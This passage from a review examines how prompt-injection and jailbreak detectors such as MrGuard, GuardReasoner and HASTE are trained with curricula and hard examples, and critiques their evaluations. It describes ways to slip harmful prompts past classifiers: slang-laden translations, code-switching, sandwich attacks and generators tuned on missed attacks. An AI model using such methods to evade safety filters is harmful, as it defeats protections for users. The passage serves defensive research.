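With two classes, the developer must also decide which kind of hard example comes first. If hard attacks come last, the detector may lose some of its tolerance for odd but harmless prompts. Cai and colleagues saw this kind of forgetting between attack strengths. The reverse order may cause the detector to start missing disguised attacks. Gupta and colleagues propose starting with disguised benign prompts and gradually adding harder attacks, but they leave this for future work. Few studies have tested any such schedule on a prompt classifier.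 One of them trained MrGuard, a multilingual detector, with a three-stage curriculum.

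## MrGuard: a three-stage curriculum for a multilingual prompt classifier

MrGuard is a language model that receives a prompt, writes out its reasoning and ends with the verdict "safe" or "unsafe". Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built it because detectors trained mainly on English often miss harmful requests written in other languages. Their curriculum starts with English prompts and close translations, then adds prompts full of slang and local references. Scores were one to two points higher with the curriculum than without it, but two of the three test sets in that comparison contain only harmful prompts, so they can't measure false alarms.

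### Data and supervised fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues started from about 30,300 English prompts in Aegis 2.0, a public dataset with safe and unsafe labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each label. It also translated 2,000 of the prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish and judged the safety of each translation. The researchers dropped translations whose judgement contradicted the original label.

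They used these examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For a translated prompt, the target answer contained reasoning in both English and the prompt's language, followed by the label.

Most of MrGuard's lead over earlier detectors came from SFT, which had no curriculum. On RTP-LX, a set of mostly toxic texts in many languages, GuardReasoner, an English-trained detector that also writes out its reasoning, had an average F1 of about 72 over eight languages. MrGuard reached 84.05 after SFT alone and 89.27 after all its training.

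Newer multilingual detectors, which Yang and colleagues did not test, come closer to MrGuard's performance. MrGuard averaged 91.0 on RTP-LX across the five languages in its training data. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports averages of 90.4 for Qwen3Guard-4B and 89.1 for PolyGuard on the same languages. The two papers may use different labels for RTP-LX, though their averages for WildGuard are only about two points apart.

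### Scoring difficulty by back-translation

For the second stage of training, which used GRPO, the researchers sampled another 2,000 English prompts. GPT-4o-mini translated each one into the four other languages and also wrote two adapted versions per language, with slang and references to local places, institutions or food. A separate translation model turned every version back into English. A sentence encoder then measured the cosine similarity s between the back-translation and the English original:

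- Level 0: s > 0.85
- Level 1: 0.7 < s ≤ 0.85
- Level 2: s ≤ 0.7

English prompts always have level 0. Training starts with level 0 prompts in the first epoch, or pass through the data, then adds level 1 in the second and level 2 in the third.

Suppose the English prompt asks where to buy an illegal pistol. A Mexican version might call the pistol a "fierro", slang that literally means "iron", and mention the Tepito market. The translation model might turn this into a question about buying an iron in Tepito. The similarity would be low, so training would not include the prompt until the third epoch.

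This score measures distance from the English original and doesn't depend on the detector's own mistakes. A level-2 prompt may be easy for the detector if the slang is common in its pretraining data. Ordinary translations receive a score too, so a plain request can end up in level 2 just because the translation model translated it badly.

Yang and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as "progressively added", which suggests that the earlier prompts remain in the training set. If so, the detector trains on each level-0 prompt three times, each level-1 prompt twice and each level-2 prompt once. The schedule would then give earlier prompts more weight as well as putting them first. According to an appendix, GRPO training lasts one epoch, which fits this schedule only if it means one epoch per stage.

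### The reward

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. MrGuard's reward is the sum of four terms.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the answer contains a properly formatted verdict, −1 otherwise |
| Correctness | 1 if the verdict matches the label, −1 otherwise |
| Uncertainty | The confidence of a separate small classifier that uses the reasoning to judge the prompt, from 0 to 1; negative if MrGuard's verdict is wrong |
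| Language | 0.5 at level 1 and 1.0 at level 2 for reasoning in the prompt's language |

For a level-2 prompt in Arabic and a classifier confidence of 0.9, a correct answer with Arabic reasoning earns a reward of 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.9, and a correct answer with English reasoning earns 2.9. A wrong answer with Arabic reasoning earns only 0.1, so the reward depends far more on whether the answer is correct than on the language of the reasoning.

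The higher language bonus at level 2 does not automatically give hard prompts more influence. GRPO computes the advantage of answer i, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r contains the rewards for all answers to that prompt. If half the answers use Arabic, half use English and all else is equal, the Arabic answers get an advantage of 1 and the English ones −1, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 1.0. The size of the bonus matters only when the other terms also vary. This may be why a constant bonus of 0.5 gave almost the same results, with F1 changing by less than half a point on all five test sets.

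Dividing by the standard deviation can also make GRPO weight prompts by difficulty, even without a curriculum. When nearly all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so a rare different answer gets a large advantage. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the software library used for MrGuard, this step may introduce a bias related to question difficulty.

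The language reward achieved its main purpose, which was to make MrGuard reason in the prompt's language. With the reward, MrGuard did this about 99 percent of the time. Without it, MrGuard never did so for prompts in Arabic, Chinese or Russian. Removing the reward slightly raised F1 on two test sets and lowered it on the third. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of nine base models, likewise found that rewarding reasoning in the prompt's language often lowers performance only slightly.

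### How much came from GRPO and how much from the curriculum

To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues compared the finished detector with a version trained by SFT alone and a version trained with GRPO but no curriculum. They tested all three on RTP-LX, the Aya red-teaming set of harmful prompts, and six topics from XSafety, including crime, insults and role-play instructions. The table gives F1 averaged over languages.

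| | RTP-LX | Aya | XSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 84.05 | 95.05 | 88.78 |
| SFT and GRPO, no curriculum | 87.02 | 97.20 | 91.55 |
| SFT and GRPO with curriculum | 89.27 | 98.18 | 93.48 |
| Gain from GRPO | 2.97 | 2.15 | 2.77 |
| Further gain with curriculum | 2.25 | 0.98 | 1.93 |

GRPO without a curriculum produced 57 to 69 percent of the total gain over SFT, depending on the test set. Adding the curriculum produced the rest. Some of that additional gain may be noise, because Yang and colleagues report one result per version and no variation between training runs.

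MrGuard's test of other similarity cut-offs, scored only on the five training languages, gives a rough idea of the noise. With the lower cut-off fixed at 0.7, F1 on XSafety was 93.18 for an upper cut-off of 0.8, 94.33 for the chosen value of 0.85, and 92.81 for 0.9. Scores on RTP-LX and Aya were also highest at 0.85. The best cut-off could really lie in such a narrow range, but random variation, or picking the cut-off after seeing the scores, would produce the same pattern. Moving the cut-off by 0.05 changed the XSafety score by 1.2 to 1.5 points, compared with a gain of 1.9 points from the whole curriculum.

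### What the version without a curriculum trained on

Yang and colleagues do not specify the training data for the detector trained without a curriculum. They may have trained it on the same translations and adapted prompts in shuffled order. If so, the comparison tests the schedule, although repeating the easy prompts more often could still explain part of the gain.

The other possibility is that it never trained on the adapted prompts. The gain could then come entirely from the composition of the training data, because only the curriculum version would have trained on slang and local references. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to "gradually increasing the difficulty of training inputs", which fits the first possibility better but does not rule out the second.

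Testing the effect of order alone would require training on each prompt as many times as the curriculum does, with all the repetitions shuffled together. Yang and colleagues also did not test a hard-to-easy order or a growing pool in random order, so their experiment does not establish whether the gain depends on starting with the easy prompts.

### Adapted prompts with changed meanings

Low similarity after back-translation can mean that the adapted prompt is hard, that the translation model made a mistake, or that GPT-4o-mini changed the meaning. In the pistol example, the Spanish prompt is still a request for a weapon, and only the back-translation is wrong. If GPT-4o-mini had turned the request into a harmless question about a market, the similarity would also be low, but the "unsafe" label would be wrong.

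For each of three languages, one volunteer native speaker checked a sample of 100 sentences. The volunteers gave a sentence 2 points if it kept its meaning and its safety label still applied, 1 if only the label still applied, and 0 if the label no longer applied. The table shows the average scores for plain translations and the two kinds of adapted prompt.

| | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
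| Plain translation | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| "Local" version | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
| "Challenging" version | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

An average of 1.32 means that between 34 and 68 percent of the challenging Arabic prompts had lost their original meaning or label. At most 34 percent had lost the label, but the averages do not show the exact share. Yang and colleagues describe rechecking the labels of the translations used in SFT, but not those of the adapted prompts used in GRPO.

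Prompts whose meaning changed are likely to have low similarity, so the last stage probably contains the most wrong labels. If the easier prompts remain in the pool, the detector trains on the least reliable labels only once, after it has learned from better ones. Protection from bad labels could therefore explain part of MrGuard's gain. Easy-to-hard order also helped with noisy data in the image experiments.

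Wrong labels could also inflate the test scores. If GPT-4o-mini softened some harmful requests while adapting them but kept their harmful labels, training would reward MrGuard for flagging harmless text. On a test set containing only attacks, the extra flagging would raise the score.

### F1 without benign prompts

Yang and colleagues treat every prompt in Aya, XSafety and MultiJail, another multilingual set of attacks, as unsafe. A detector cannot raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is always 1. With R as the recall, F1 reduces to

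F1 = 2R / (1 + R), and so R = F1 / (2 − F1).

A detector that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score. Converting the ablation results to missed attacks makes clearer what they measure. The converted figures are approximate because the published F1 scores are averages over several languages.

| | Aya: attacks missed | XSafety: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9.4% | 20.2% |
| SFT and GRPO, no curriculum | 5.4% | 15.6% |
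| SFT and GRPO with curriculum | 3.6% | 12.2% |

With the curriculum, the detector missed about a third fewer attacks on Aya and a fifth fewer on XSafety. These reductions are larger than the F1 gains suggest, but the detector could have achieved them by becoming more likely to flag any prompt. Aegis 2.0 contains both harmful and harmless prompts, so the adapted prompts should include harmless ones, and the curriculum might also have reduced false alarms on unfamiliar slang. Neither test set can show which of these happened.

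A detector can raise false alarms on RTP-LX, but the dataset is a poor test of them. Its annotators rated toxicity from 1 to 5, and Yang and colleagues counted any prompt with an average above 1 as unsafe, so only prompts that every annotator rated 1 counted as benign. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes the set as about 1,000 toxic prompts per language, so benign prompts may be scarce. If they make up less than about 19 percent of the set, a detector that flags everything would have a higher F1 than MrGuard's 89.27.

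The toxic prompts in RTP-LX also differ from typical jailbreaks. *SalamahBench* (2026), an evaluation of Arabic models, notes that many are conversational and implicitly toxic, with no explicit request for harmful action.

The best clue about MrGuard's false alarms comes from an analysis of its mistakes on RTP-LX. GPT-4.1-mini examined the reasoning behind the wrong verdicts and found that MrGuard had cited a risk absent from the prompt in 95 percent of the English cases and 70 percent of the Hindi ones. MrGuard usually cites no risk when it misses an attack, so most of these mistakes were probably false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for the version trained without the curriculum, so it is unclear whether the curriculum made false alarms more or less common.

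Two detectors with nearly equal F1 can differ widely on hard benign prompts. *Exstill* (2026) compares its multilingual detector with Qwen3Guard-4B, and their F1 scores were within one point of each other on all four combined measures. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Exstill's detector flagged 9.8 percent, less than half of Qwen3Guard-4B's rate. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports recall and the false-positive rate alongside F1, which would reveal such a difference.

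### Mixed languages and sandwich attacks

The researchers also tested MrGuard on two ways to disguise attacks with a second language. In code-switching, GPT mixed English and another language within a single harmful prompt. In the sandwich attack, the harmful prompt sat between harmless questions in Vietnamese. The table converts the F1 scores to approximate percentages of missed attacks. "Before" means the English prompts for code-switching, and the original prompts in all the tested languages for the sandwich attack.

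| Attack and test set | MrGuard before | MrGuard after | GuardReasoner before | GuardReasoner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-switching, MultiJail | 3.5 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 13.2 |
| Code-switching, XSafety | 13.1 | 14.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| Sandwich, MultiJail | 6.8 | 17.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Sandwich, XSafety | 12.2 | 31.7 | 30.1 | 40.2 |

MrGuard missed fewer attacks than GuardReasoner in every test, and code-switching barely affected it. The sandwich attack affected it more, although some other detectors failed almost completely against that attack. Llama Guard 3, a detector from Meta, missed about 95 percent of the sandwiched MultiJail prompts.

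Yang and colleagues conclude that MrGuard loses less F1 under these attacks than the other detectors. This holds for the sandwich attack on MultiJail, where F1 fell by 5.8 points for MrGuard and 6.3 for GuardReasoner. However, the share of attacks missed rose by about 10 points for MrGuard and 9 for GuardReasoner, because near the top of the scale a small drop in F1 corresponds to a larger drop in recall. On XSafety, MrGuard lost more on both measures, with F1 falling by 12.4 points compared with 7.4 for GuardReasoner.

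These tests did not include the version trained without a curriculum, so they cannot show whether the curriculum made MrGuard more resistant. They also had no harmless prompts of the same kind, such as an everyday question in two languages or a benign request between Vietnamese questions. Multilingual people often write such prompts, and a detector that had learned to treat mixed languages as a sign of attack would flag them while scoring well on both tests.

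## GuardReasoner and its successors: a second training stage on borderline prompts

MrGuard sets each prompt's difficulty before training, based on the prompt's distance from an English original. GuardReasoner (January 2025) instead measures difficulty by how inconsistent the detector's own verdicts are. It trains the detector on every example, has it judge each one several times, and then trains it further on the examples where its verdicts disagree. Later detectors reuse this idea with other training methods. The extra stage has usually changed F1 by about a point or less, and has sometimes lowered it. No experiment has separated the effect of choosing borderline examples from the effect of training for longer.

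### All examples first, then the borderline ones

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to read a user's prompt together with a chat model's response. Each model writes out its reasoning, then judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. A jailbreak detector needs only the judgment about the prompt.

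The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 127,544 labelled examples from four public datasets, about two thirds of them from WildGuard's training set. GPT-4o received each example with its correct labels and wrote the reasoning that leads to them, in 3.6 steps on average. The detector learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the labels.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned detector answers each training example k times, with enough randomness that its answers can differ. If all k answers are right or all are wrong, the example drops out. If they are mixed, Liu and colleagues pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random and use them as the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. They call this hard-sample DPO, and its loss is

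L = −E[α · log σ(A − B)], with

A = β · log(P_θ(correct answer) / P_ref(correct answer)) and

B = β · log(P_θ(incorrect answer) / P_ref(incorrect answer)).

Here E is the average over all pairs, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P_θ is the probability under the model in training, and P_ref is the probability under the frozen first-stage model. The constant β, set to 0.01, controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. Apart from α, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The weight α depends on how many of the k answers were wrong:

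α = 1 + Norm(k_wrong − k_right, γ), with γ = 0.2.

Norm rescales the difference to between −0.2 and 0.2. For example, if the detector answers eight times, Norm could divide the difference by eight and multiply it by 0.2. At the start of the stage, the two models are identical, so A and B are both zero and each pair's loss is 0.69 times its weight.

| Wrong answers out of 8 | k_wrong − k_right | Weight α | Loss at the start |
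|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | Example dropped | – |
| 1 | −6 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 6 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 8 | Example dropped | – |

An example with seven wrong answers therefore affects the parameters about 1.35 times as much as an example with one. Whatever form Norm takes, this ratio cannot exceed 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. The weighting is mild compared with the selection, which gives excluded examples a weight of zero.

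The detector also gets no extra training on the hardest attacks, because when it misses a jailbreak all eight times, there is no correct answer to prefer. A jailbreak that it catches once in a hundred attempts has only about an 8 percent chance of producing a mix of right and wrong answers in eight tries. To widen the selection, Liu and colleagues trained three more models on different parts of the data and added the examples on which those models gave mixed answers. The pooled set contained 23,000 pairs for the smallest detector and 14,000 to 15,000 for the other two.

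The second stage drops the easy examples, whereas some other developers keep some alongside the hard ones. However, Liu and colleagues added the first stage's loss to the second stage's, with a weight of 2, to reduce the risk that the model would collapse.

### What each stage added

Liu and colleagues tested the detector after each stage on six sets of prompts, five of responses and two of refusals. The table shows F1 for prompts alone and the average F1 over the three tasks.

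| Training | 1B: prompts | 1B: average | 3B: prompts | 3B: average | 8B: prompts | 8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning | 78.57 | 81.01 | 80.00 | 81.94 | 80.35 | 83.34 |
| Then DPO on the detector's own borderline examples | 78.12 | 81.53 | 80.17 | 82.15 | 80.92 | 83.59 |
| Then DPO on the pooled borderline examples instead | 77.18 | 81.98 | 80.80 | 82.61 | 81.09 | 84.04 |

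The average rises at every model size. F1 on prompts rises by 0.7 to 0.8 points for the larger models but falls by 1.4 points for the smallest, whose average improves mainly because refusal detection gains three points.

Those gains may be no larger than the variation between training runs, which Liu and colleagues do not report. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of that variation. It started from GuardReasoner's finished models and trained a successor at each size with three random seeds. Across seeds, the standard deviation of F1 on prompts was 0.9 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.7 at 8 billion.

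SFT on reasoning appears to matter much more. Models trained on the same four datasets with labels alone scored 70.7, 78.1 and 66.1 on prompts, from smallest to largest, or 2 to 14 points lower. However, this baseline is erratic. The largest model did worse than both the smallest and an identical model trained on WildGuard's data alone, which scored 74.3. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) reported a much smaller gap in a similar comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildGuard's data. F1 on prompts was 83.4 with labels alone and 84.6 with reasoning.

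The GuardReasoner ablation also doesn't show why the second stage helps where it does. It has no version that applies DPO to the same number of randomly chosen examples, and none that sets every weight to 1, so the gain could come from the selection, the weighting, the switch to DPO or the two extra passes of training. It doesn't test training order either, because the developers can't identify the borderline examples until the first stage has finished.

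### Repeating the difficult examples

Sreedhar and colleagues tried a simpler second stage. They had noticed that training on 5,000 random examples with reasoning produced an F1 of 84.2, almost the same as the 84.1 from WildGuard's full training set. They could therefore search the rest of the labelled data for difficult examples.

They sampled four answers to each training example, and all four were correct for 85 percent of the examples. They classed an example as difficult if two or three answers were correct, added a second copy of the difficult examples to the full training set, and ran another round of SFT. Unlike GuardReasoner's second stage, this keeps the easy examples and roughly doubles the weight of the difficult ones.

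Four answers are a noisy measure of difficulty. If the detector judges a prompt correctly 90 percent of the time, it has a 34 percent chance of getting two or three of the four answers right. The chance is the same for a prompt it judges correctly only 30 percent of the time. The "difficult" set therefore includes many examples the detector handles well and omits many it usually gets wrong.

Sreedhar and colleagues describe the result as a small but consistent gain of 0.5 percent. Average F1 rose from 84.1 for the model trained once on the full set to 84.8, but most of the improvement was in judging responses. On prompts, F1 rose from 84.6 to 84.9, which is still below the 85.2 scored by the model trained once on 5,000 random examples. The study had no control model that repeated a random set of examples, so the average gain may not depend on difficulty.

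GRPO on the difficult examples made the detector worse. In the best attempt, F1 rose by 1 percent on one set of responses and fell by 1 to 2 percent on every other test, for an overall loss of 1.1 percent. Sreedhar and colleagues varied the learning rate, the randomness of the answers and the number of answers per group, and found no setting that beat plain SFT. They suggest that a detector already trained on the reasoning of a much stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1, is hard to improve. MrGuard improved with GRPO, but its developers used newly translated and adapted prompts rather than reusing examples from the first stage.

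### Dropping trivial and impossible examples

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended GuardReasoner to images, video and audio in *GuardReasoner-Omni* and replaced DPO with GRPO. After SFT on 181,000 examples, they sampled several answers to each example and kept only the examples with a mix of correct and incorrect answers for GRPO. They dropped examples with all correct answers as trivial and those with all incorrect answers as impossible.

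If the reward depended only on correctness, this filter would mostly save computing time, since such examples give GRPO no training signal. But Zhu and colleagues also reward brevity. An answer earns half a point for the right verdict on the prompt and half for the right verdict on the response. If both are right, it loses up to a fixed amount for exceeding a target length. Five correct answers of different lengths would therefore earn different rewards, and without the filter, part of the training would go toward shortening answers to easy examples. The filter removes these examples at the start, although others can become trivial as the detector improves.

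GRPO raised average F1 on prompts in all four media from 85.3 to 86.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 85.4 to 86.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. In the ablation, adding the length penalty cut the average answer from about 280 tokens to 177 and barely changed F1 on prompts. Zhu and colleagues did not train a version on unfiltered examples, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown.

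For scale, their comparison on text prompts includes Qwen3Guard-4B, which has a middle category for controversial prompts. Its F1 is 84.3 if those prompts count as safe and 76.4 if they count as harmful, a difference of about eight points without any retraining.

### How hard the examples should be

None of these detector experiments compares levels of difficulty within the borderline group. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) made that comparison for school mathematics problems in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*. They trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO. Each time a problem came up in training, they sampled eight answers and used the problem to update the model only if the number of correct answers fell within a chosen band.

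One version trained only on the medium band, which contained problems with three to five correct answers out of eight. Another moved through five overlapping bands, from problems with five to seven correct answers down to those with one to three. When accuracy on a separate set of problems for the current band stopped improving, training moved to the next band, starting from the best model so far.

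| Training | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO on all problems | 64.44% |
| All problems in a fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.22% |
| Medium band throughout (3–5 correct) | 64.49% |
| Staged, best model from the moderately hard band (2–4 correct) | 65.91% |
| Staged, after 100 further updates in the hardest band (1–3 correct) | 64.05% |

The moderately hard band beat the medium one in all three runs, and the gain disappeared with the hardest band in all three. Li and colleagues did not test why, but the GRPO formula may explain the pattern. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. With three correct, the advantages are about 1.3 and −0.8, and the model still has several correct answers to learn from on a problem it has yet to master. With only one correct, that answer has an advantage of about 2.6,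 so training strongly reinforces it even if the model reached it by luck or faulty reasoning.

Too much training could also explain part of the decline. In two of the three runs, accuracy on the moderately hard band's separate problems had already dropped sharply before training moved to the hardest band, in one case from 64.4 to 55.2 percent within 100 updates of its peak. Li and colleagues started the hardest band from the peak model, but a similar drop might have followed in any band. The third run is better evidence against the hardest band, because its accuracy barely changed after the peak in the moderately hard band, then fell from 51.3 to 45.2 percent on the hardest band's problems.

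The fixed easy-to-hard order comes closest to testing the effect of order alone. It beat standard GRPO by 0.8 points on average and was ahead in every run, but there was no reversed or fixed random order for comparison. Li and colleagues warn that their staged version also had fewer problems to train on than the others, so difficulty was not the only difference.

These bands do not apply directly to jailbreak detectors. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so solving it three times in eight can be a sign of partial skill. A detector chooses between only two verdicts, so if it agrees with the label three times in eight, it usually gives the opposite verdict, which means that the detector has a systematic weakness or the label is wrong.

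### Mislabelled examples among the borderline ones

The main objection to a second stage on borderline examples is that many of them may be mislabelled, because the ambiguous prompts that detectors classify inconsistently are likely to be hard for annotators to label too.

GuardReasoner's selection rule cannot detect a wrong label. Suppose the detector classifies a prompt as benign in seven of eight answers. If the label is "benign", the example has one wrong answer and a weight of 0.85 in the worked case. If an annotator mistakenly labelled the same prompt "harmful", the example has seven wrong answers and a weight of 1.15. The rule selects the example either way, but gives it more weight with the wrong label, which trains the detector towards the wrong verdict. The limit on the weights reduces this harm but does not eliminate it. GuardReasoner-Omni's filter has the same weakness, though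 both methods discard mislabelled examples when the detector gives the same verdict every time.

Sreedhar and colleagues present their method as a way to separate difficult examples from annotation noise. They count an example as difficult only if at least half of the detector's answers match the label. If the detector calls a prompt benign in three of four answers, this rule selects the example when the label is "benign" and excludes it when the label is "harmful". If the prompt really is an attack, the rule excludes a correctly labelled jailbreak that the detector catches only once in four attempts, which is the kind of missed attack that most needs more training. Sreedhar and colleagues do not report checking the labels of the examples they selected or rejected, so it is unclear how often the rule excludes a labelling error and how often it excludes a real attack.

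GuardReasoner's developers did check labels in their test sets. They sampled cases where the 8-billion-parameter detector disagreed with the original label and asked three annotators, who could see the detector's verdict and explanation, to relabel them. With the revised labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9.

This overstates the number of wrong labels. The annotators reviewed only cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original labels, so any change favoured GuardReasoner, and its explanations may have swayed them. Other models' scores are a better guide. With the same revised labels, F1 rose from 78.0 to 81.3 for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and from 68.5 to 69.4 for Llama Guard 3. GPT-4o's gain suggests that some original labels were wrong, but it isn't independent evidence, because GuardReasoner learned from GPT-4o's reasoning. Even a three-point gain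 from revising the test labels is several times the gain from hard-sample DPO on prompts.

As a more direct test, annotators could relabel a random sample of the selected training examples without seeing the detector's verdict, then compare the label error rate with that of the easy examples. The developers could also repeat the second stage with the corrected labels.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

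None of these detector papers reports missed attacks and false alarms separately in its main results. They all rely on F1, which combines the two. For GuardReasoner, Liu and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve on two test sets. This measure covers all thresholds but still combines the two errors, and they report it only for the finished detectors.

The smallest GuardReasoner model gained 6.3 points of F1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when DPO followed SFT. Because HarmBench has no benign prompts, this gain means that missed attacks fell from about 18 to 7 percent. Over all six prompt sets, however, F1 dropped by 1.4 points, which implies an average loss of about 1.7 points on the other five. Those losses could come from more false alarms on the sets that contain benign prompts, as would happen with a lower threshold, or from more missed attacks of other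 kinds.

GRPO seems to have had the opposite effect in the experiments by Sreedhar and colleagues. Their GRPO-trained detectors tended to miss more harmful examples. They tried to correct this by penalising false alarms and missed attacks differently in the reward, but the overall F1 was still lower than the SFT model's.

### REALGUARD: a curriculum for removing written reasoning

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes out its reasoning. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model takes 792 milliseconds per input, compared with 57 for REALGUARD, which reasons in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally. REALGUARD's training has a three-stage curriculum, but the stages are not based on the difficulty of the prompts.

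Each training example comes with three pieces of written reasoning: c₁ about the prompt, c₂ about whether the response is a refusal, and c₃ about whether the response is harmful. The curriculum replaces them one at a time with sequences of hidden states, H₁, H₂ and H₃:

- Stage 1: H₁, c₂, c₃
- Stage 2: H₁, H₂, c₃
- Stage 3: H₁, H₂, H₃

The schedule therefore removes the detector's written reasoning at the same stage for a blunt malware request as for an elaborate role-play. It changes the form of the detector's reasoning and does not order, select or weight prompts by difficulty.

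REALGUARD's F1, averaged over the three tasks, was 1.2, 1.8 and 1.0 points higher than GuardReasoner's at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each REALGUARD model started from a finished GuardReasoner model, so these gains include the effect of further training. Liu, Li and colleagues report that the curriculum itself improves classification, but their ablations use single representative runs instead of the three seeds used for the main results.

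## HASTE and JailbreaksOverTime: retraining on attacks as they are missed or appear

GuardReasoner searched for borderline examples once, in a fixed set of training data. Jailbreaks keep changing after a detector goes into use, so HASTE and JailbreaksOverTime retrain the detector repeatedly. HASTE adds an attack to the training data when the detector misses it, while JailbreaksOverTime adds prompts by date. Both kinds of retraining made detectors more accurate, although most of HASTE's gain came from fewer false alarms.

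A detector that is repeatedly retrained may forget older attacks if it trains only on new ones, and it may start to flag almost everything if all the new examples are attacks.

### HASTE: a loop built on missed attacks

HASTE searches for prompts that a prompt-injection detector misses and adds them to the detector's training data. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the system at the security company Palo Alto Networks and uses "hard negative" to mean a missed attack.

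In each round, GPT-4o writes new prompts based on samples of five known attacks. A target model answers each new prompt, and a judge model rates the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10. The system can then vary the prompt's wording, spelling or layout before the detector labels it. Attacks that the detector labels benign can serve as samples for the next round.

Chen and colleagues started with about 4,500 attacks and held out 1,000 for testing. They retrained an existing classifier from Protect AI after the fifth and tenth rounds. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the original classifier's accuracy on newly generated prompts. The last two give the retrained classifier's accuracy on the held-out prompts, on which the original scored 82.1 percent.

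| Samples for each new prompt | Original, round 1 | Original, round 10 | Retrained after round 5 | Retrained after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five starting attacks | 95.7 | 93.5 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
| Five starting attacks, result reworded | 67.4 | 66.2 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Three starting attacks, two missed | 81.6 | 83.5 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Five missed attacks | 58.6 | 55.2 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Five missed attacks, result reworded | 37.0 | 31.8 | 93.2 | 94.2 |

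Building new prompts from missed attacks made them much harder to detect, and nearly all of the increase in difficulty came in the first round. These two columns use the same classifier in every round, so later rounds kept testing the same weaknesses.

The harder prompts did not produce a clearly better detector. Chen and colleagues emphasise that versions trained on missed attacks reached the same accuracy in five rounds as the plain starting attacks gave after ten. But rewording the starting attacks, without selecting any missed ones, also gave 93.9 percent accuracy after five rounds, as high as any version that used missed attacks. Differences of about a point could easily be sampling error on a test set of this size.

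Some of the "missed attacks" may also have been harmless. In the first round, 65 percent of the new prompts received the judge's lowest score, meaning that either the target model refused or the prompt asked for nothing harmful. Chen and colleagues give the cut-off for keeping a prompt as 2 in one place and 1 in another, and with a cut-off of 1 the judge would remove nothing.

### Where HASTE's gain came from

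Chen and colleagues also report accuracy separately for benign prompts and four types of attack. The next table shows those figures as error rates after round 5. "Altered" prompts have changes in wording, spelling and layout. The ranges cover the four attack types.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed attacks | False alarms, altered | Missed attacks, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.6% | 2.4–7.2% | 72.4% | 1.6–7.9% |
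| Retrained, starting attacks | 36.5% | 1.6–7.1% | 63.3% | 1.6–9.4% |
| Retrained, three starting and two missed | 9.7% | 1.0–4.7% | 9.7% | 8.7–18.1% |
| Retrained, missed attacks only | 10.3% | 2.0–3.9% | 10.3% | 5.2–13.4% |

The original classifier caught most held-out attacks, but it flagged almost a third of the benign prompts. Retraining on missed attacks cut those false alarms by about 20 percentage points and reduced missed attacks by only a few points. On altered prompts, false alarms fell by more than 60 points while missed attacks rose. Raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms and increase missed attacks, so without a comparison at a fixed false-positive rate, it is unclear how much retraining improved the tradeoff between the two.

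Some of these figures may be copying errors. Several published rows are identical for versions trained with and without altered prompts, even though those versions differ in overall accuracy.

In the rounds with altered prompts, part of the drop in scores could come from false alarms, although Chen and colleagues describe the falling scores as missed attacks. They describe the test data in each round as half benign, and on the held-out prompts, altering the text more than doubled the original classifier's false alarms while barely changing how many attacks it caught.

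### Training against an adapting generator

HASTE's generator receives missed attacks as samples but does not otherwise learn from the detector's mistakes. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained the generator as well as the detector. Their detector, built at Apple, is a small language model with 300 million parameters.

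The method first trains the detector and measures its loss on every training example. It then discards the 20% of examples with the highest loss, which are likely to include labelling errors, and keeps the remaining examples whose loss is above average. With the ten toy scores used earlier, this rule discards the detector's two worst mistakes, the benign prompt at 0.85 and the attack at 0.30, and keeps only the attack at 0.45 and the benign prompt at 0.60.

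A larger language model then trains on the selected examples and writes 10,000 new ones for the detector. A further version trains this generator with GRPO, using the detector's loss as the reward. An attack that the detector scores at 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.1, and one it scores at 0.2 gets about 1.6.

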